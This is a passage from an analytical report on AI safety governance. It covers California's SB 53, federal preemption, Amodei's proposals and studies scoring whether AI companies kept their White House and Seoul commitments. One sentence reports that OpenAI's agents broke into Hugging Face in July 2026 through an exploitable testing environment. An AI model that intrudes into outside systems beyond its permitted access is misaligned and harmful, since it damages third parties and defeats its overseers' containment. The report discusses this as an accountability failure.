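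The history of the same law also supports the opposite view. California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after the technology industry objected. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) notes that the earlier bill had a section on outside audits, which SB 53 dropped. New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases. Both states ended up with laws that left out the demanding parts and stayed close to what the companies already did. Voluntary frameworks may have made that compromise easier to accept, although the industry would have opposed the stronger bills anyway.

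So far, American law has adopted the procedures from these texts but not the hardest promise, which is to withhold a model whose risks the company cannot control. Amodei's proposals of 30 November 2026 would change that. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and to let the government block dangerous training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Anthropic is already trying several of these measures voluntarily, including a 14-day wait, so its voluntary steps serve as a trial of the law he proposes.

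David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture occurs when regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves, usually by making it harder for smaller rivals to compete. Sacks had made the same charge against Anthropic a year earlier. OpenAI has drawn a similar suspicion, having lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and then asked California in August 2026 to go further. Fortune (2026) reports one expert's view that the request might help prevent a catastrophe but might also protect OpenAI's lead.

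The charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Outside testing and resident evaluators cost roughly the same for small and large developers, so they burden small ones more, unless the law exempts them as SB 53 does. A waiting period before using a much stronger model most burdens whoever has the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. And a company may benefit from a rule that the public also needs. A legislator would do better to ask whether the rule would reduce the danger by enough to justify its effect on competition, which can't be determined from Sacks's phrase.

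Meanwhile the federal government has tried to stop states from acting. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opposed what he counts as three federal attempts to prevent state regulation, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, objects that the federal government tells states not to pass AI safety laws while passing none itself. He thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard.

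There is a serious case for one national rule, because developers release the same model in every state, and three sets of deadlines and definitions add work without necessarily improving safety. SB 53 itself overrides local rules on catastrophic risk within California, presumably for a similar reason. But the effect of a federal override depends on what replaces the state laws. If Congress preempted SB 53 without replacing it, a developer that departed from its own framework would again face no penalty for the departure itself. Anyone who wanted to hold the developer to its framework would have to show that it had misled somebody or that its carelessness had caused harm.

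## Whether the promises have been kept

Penalties would matter less if companies kept their promises without them. Companies have a mixed record on the two sets of promises that are old enough to check, the White House commitments of 2023 and the promise made at Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.

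The White House text does not specify what would count as keeping a commitment, so the researchers split the eight commitments into 30 smaller promises, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment to protect model weights, for instance, became three promises: to store the weights securely, to run a programme to detect insider threats, and to give access only to staff who need it. Each company scored either one point or zero on each promise, which required 480 scoring decisions.

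They also wrote a test for each promise. To earn the point for "empowering trust and safety teams", a company had to name such a team, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

The researchers counted as evidence only material that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. They read model documentation, policies and announcements, used an AI search tool to find more, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For promises about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Two of them scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so this is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, though the researchers call it substantial. They attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording,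 which makes the figure a rough measure of how imprecise the commitments are.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, and Nvidia and Salesforce each scored 50%. Adobe, Cohere, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI scored between 37% and 47%, and Apple came last with 13%.

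The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the July group's extra two months explain little of the gap. The researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. This nearly repeats the first comparison, because the Forum's six members were all the July signatories except Inflection, which scored only 37%.

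| Commitment | Average score | Details behind the average |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies whose models make neither got full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 describe what their models can do; five report safety tests |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Twelve got the point for safety research, two for empowering safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum; two shared non-public information with the US government |
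| Attacking their own models | 35% | Two covered every danger the text lists |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | Nobody got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for finding flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The paper gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in its summary but 22.9% in its results. The figures differ because the charts give Palantir full marks, while the text lists it among the eleven companies that scored zero. The 17% figure fits the text better, since the text also says that no company got full marks.

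OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest on model weight security, with two of three points each. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats. The researchers accept that a company could weaken its security by describing it in too much detail. But each of the three practices was disclosed by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

### What the scores leave out

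A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish anything about how they kept their word. Adobe, for example, disclosed that its staff attack its image generator, Firefly, to find flaws, but it got no point because it did not make clear which risks this testing covers.

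This affects the score for model weights most. Suppose 12 of the 16 companies guarded their weights well but only three described how. The study would credit only those three. The low average is therefore good evidence that outsiders cannot check this commitment, but much weaker evidence that companies neglect it.

Companies could also earn points without doing much. Anthropic got a full score for marking AI-generated audio and images because its models produced neither. (The eight companies whose models did averaged 84%, still the highest for any commitment.) Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Where the text was vague, the researchers gave credit for constructive steps that met a minimum standard, even if the company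 was doing something contradictory elsewhere. This was defensible, since the commitment to "protecting children" doesn't specify how much protection is enough, but it makes a vague promise easy to score as kept.

Companies sometimes judged their own compliance more generously than the researchers did. Meta said it had kept the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding security flaws but did not say that they covered its AI systems.

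Some companies may have scored zero on promises that barely applied to them. The July 2023 text covers only models more powerful than the industry's best, while the study scores every company's flagship model. The researchers also doubt that it makes sense to ask a company that develops few models how it protects model weights.

OpenAI, the company with the highest score, is also the one whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It received full marks for attacking its own models, and probably deserved them, because the study scored companies on whether they looked for dangers, not on whether their test environments could contain them. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that California's attorney general blames the intrusion on OpenAI's choice to use "a flawed and exploitable testing environment". The White House commitments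 included no promise about containment, so a company could keep all of them and still have this accident.

Repeating the study today would be harder. Stanford CRFM asks companies to submit reports about themselves for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores how much developers disclose. In 2024, 74% of the companies it contacted agreed, but only 30% did in 2025. If companies are publishing less, their compliance scores could fall even if their conduct has not changed.

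### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

The Seoul promise avoids most of these problems because it was a promise to publish a document. The deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, so anyone could check then whether the document had been published.

| Date | Signatories with a published framework | Changes and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Around the deadline, early 2025 | 11 of 20, including 10 of the original 16 | xAI had published only a draft |
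| December 2025 | 12 of 20, including 10 of the original 16 | Nvidia had joined the list, and xAI had finished its draft |
| June 2026 | Between 12 and 18 of 20 | Zhipu had none, and Mistral had no full framework |

The first row comes from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of what companies have published. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53, applied a stricter standard in its own tracker. It found that six of the original 16 companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

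The Midas Project (2025) gave no company more than a B-, which went to Anthropic, and gave six companies an F. It found that all the companies' thresholds were vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. Whether the companies kept their Seoul commitments therefore depends on what one thinks they promised. Ten of the original 16 published a framework, six covered every required component, and perhaps none set thresholds clear enough for an outsider to use.

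Over about the next ten months, METR added only Nvidia's framework to its count, which reached twelve by December 2025. Six signatories had published nothing suitable: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for its on-device AI, but METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, as having failed to publish.

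The 2026 evidence covers only some of the eight companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had no published framework, and it advised Mistral to publish a full one. If the other six had all published frameworks by then, 18 companies would have done so in total. The total is more likely to be near 12, because little changed in the ten months after the deadline. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to send a framework to the European Commission, but sending one confidentially would not fulfil its promise to publish.

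The governments that received the promises did little in public to hold companies to them. The official list of signatories gained new names on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, according to the UK and Republic of Korea governments. The summit then ignored the Seoul commitments, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Companies that missed the deadline apparently faced few consequences beyond a bad grade from a small watchdog.

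### Whether companies follow what they published

Publishing a framework was the easy part. The Seoul companies also promised to adhere to theirs, and much less is known about that.

The broadest review of the evidence is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare. It found few outside assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks. Most frameworks were recent, companies had published little about how they applied them, and no standard external audit existed. The report also listed how fully companies meet their voluntary commitments as a gap in the evidence. It cited one study that found uneven fulfilment of earlier commitments, but this is probably the study by Wang and colleagues, so the report should not count as independent support for that finding.

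The Future of Life Institute's more recent index mostly assesses how good companies' safety practices are, rather than whether they kept their promises. Seven reviewers graded nine companies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. A company with modest promises could keep all of them and still fail. The index comes closest to judging compliance when it compares what leaders say with what their companies do. It found a gap between the two at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". At xAI, it found no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release, which makes it hard to show that the company has ignored a threshold.

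These grades call for some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share those concerns. Only five of the nine companies completed the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards.

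In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework at least three times that year, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune story. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, every new model is supposed to receive a risk level from one to three in each of four categories. The Midas Project could not find these levels for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra.

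OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it said was still the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. The Midas Project replied that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, one of the four categories. OpenAI may have assigned the levels without publishing them, in which case the dispute is again about disclosure. The Midas Project could make this accusation only because the newer framework was fairly exact. If OpenAI had promised only "appropriate" assessment, nobody could have noticed that three sets of levels were missing.

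### Promises that companies would have kept anyway

A perfect record can also mislead, because companies may have promised only what they already planned to do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this argument about treaties. They defined a treaty's "depth" as how much change it requires compared with what would have happened without it.

The White House data fit this argument quite well. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do. Such reports double as advertising, and Wang and colleagues note that the market clearly rewards them. But only five companies got the point for reporting safety evaluations, and only five for reporting the results of attacks on their models, both of which might embarrass a company. All three promises belong to the same commitment and are worded equally firmly.

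Those neglected parts also show that the commitments asked for some things companies were not already doing, since scores would otherwise have been near 100%. The study cannot separate the effect of the promise from that of existing plans on the points companies did earn, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they changed because of it.

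The Seoul record is better evidence that a promise had an effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the summit, so the promise cannot explain those. Seven more of the original signatories published frameworks afterwards, several in the last days before the deadline, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. They might have written them eventually without the promise, but it almost certainly affected when they did.

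Of three Chinese companies, Zhipu signed at Seoul and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, but the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at any of them. Signing seems to have made no difference to what these companies publish, though three companies are too few to prove much. Chinese regulation may also matter more to them than a promise made to Britain and South Korea.

The effect of the promises is becoming harder to isolate, because California has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026. The institute's index links the fuller frameworks that several companies published this year to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Crediting the Seoul commitments for a framework published in 2026 therefore requires showing that the law was not the reason.

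### Whether precision and monitoring helped

In the six examples below, taken from the 30 promises, the exact promises scored higher than the vague ones, with an average of 8 companies against about 5. This is the pattern to expect if precision made companies keep their promises, but the scores within each group vary far more than the two averages differ.

| Promise | Wording | Companies that got the point, of 16 |
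|---|---|---|
| Join a forum on safety standards | Fairly exact | 16 |
| Advance AI safety research | Vague | 12 |
| Include AI systems in existing rewards for finding flaws | Fairly exact | 7 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Vague | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Fairly exact | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | Vague | 0 |

The scores seem to depend on how demanding each promise was and how the researchers defined success. Every company earned the first point by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only two earned the fourth, because the researchers had turned the vague word "empower" into a fairly strict test. The table therefore partly reflects precision that the researchers added to the White House's wording.

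Even a much larger table would be hard to interpret. Breaches are easier to see when a promise is precise. Anthropic broke its promise when it missed its three-month deadline by three days, whereas a company that had promised to test its models "regularly" could have taken twice as long without breaking that promise. Companies may also make precise promises mainly when they are confident of keeping them, which would make precision look more effective than it is. Nobody knows which effect is larger. A company can also withdraw a demanding promise before it falls due, as Anthropic did with its pause, and the promise is then never counted as broken.

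The study's scores cannot show that monitoring improves conduct, because companies earned points only for what outsiders could see. Companies averaged 64% on public reporting, which outsiders can check by reading the reports, and 17% on protecting model weights, which they can hardly check at all. But a promise that nobody can monitor would score badly under this method even if every company kept it.

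A fair test would need someone to observe and record what companies do before and after making a promise, whether or not they publish it. Outside evaluators could now do some of this at Anthropic and OpenAI, although OpenAI has not asked any of its four evaluators to check whether it keeps its commitments. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference, calls for coordinated verification so that outsiders can compare how companies carry out their commitments and follow them over time.

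The White House accord allows a small test much sooner. If signatories that had no external auditor hire one by the 31 December deadline, and the non-signatories Amazon and Microsoft do not, the promise probably had some effect. The comparison would be imperfect, because companies that already planned to hire an auditor had less reason to refuse to sign.
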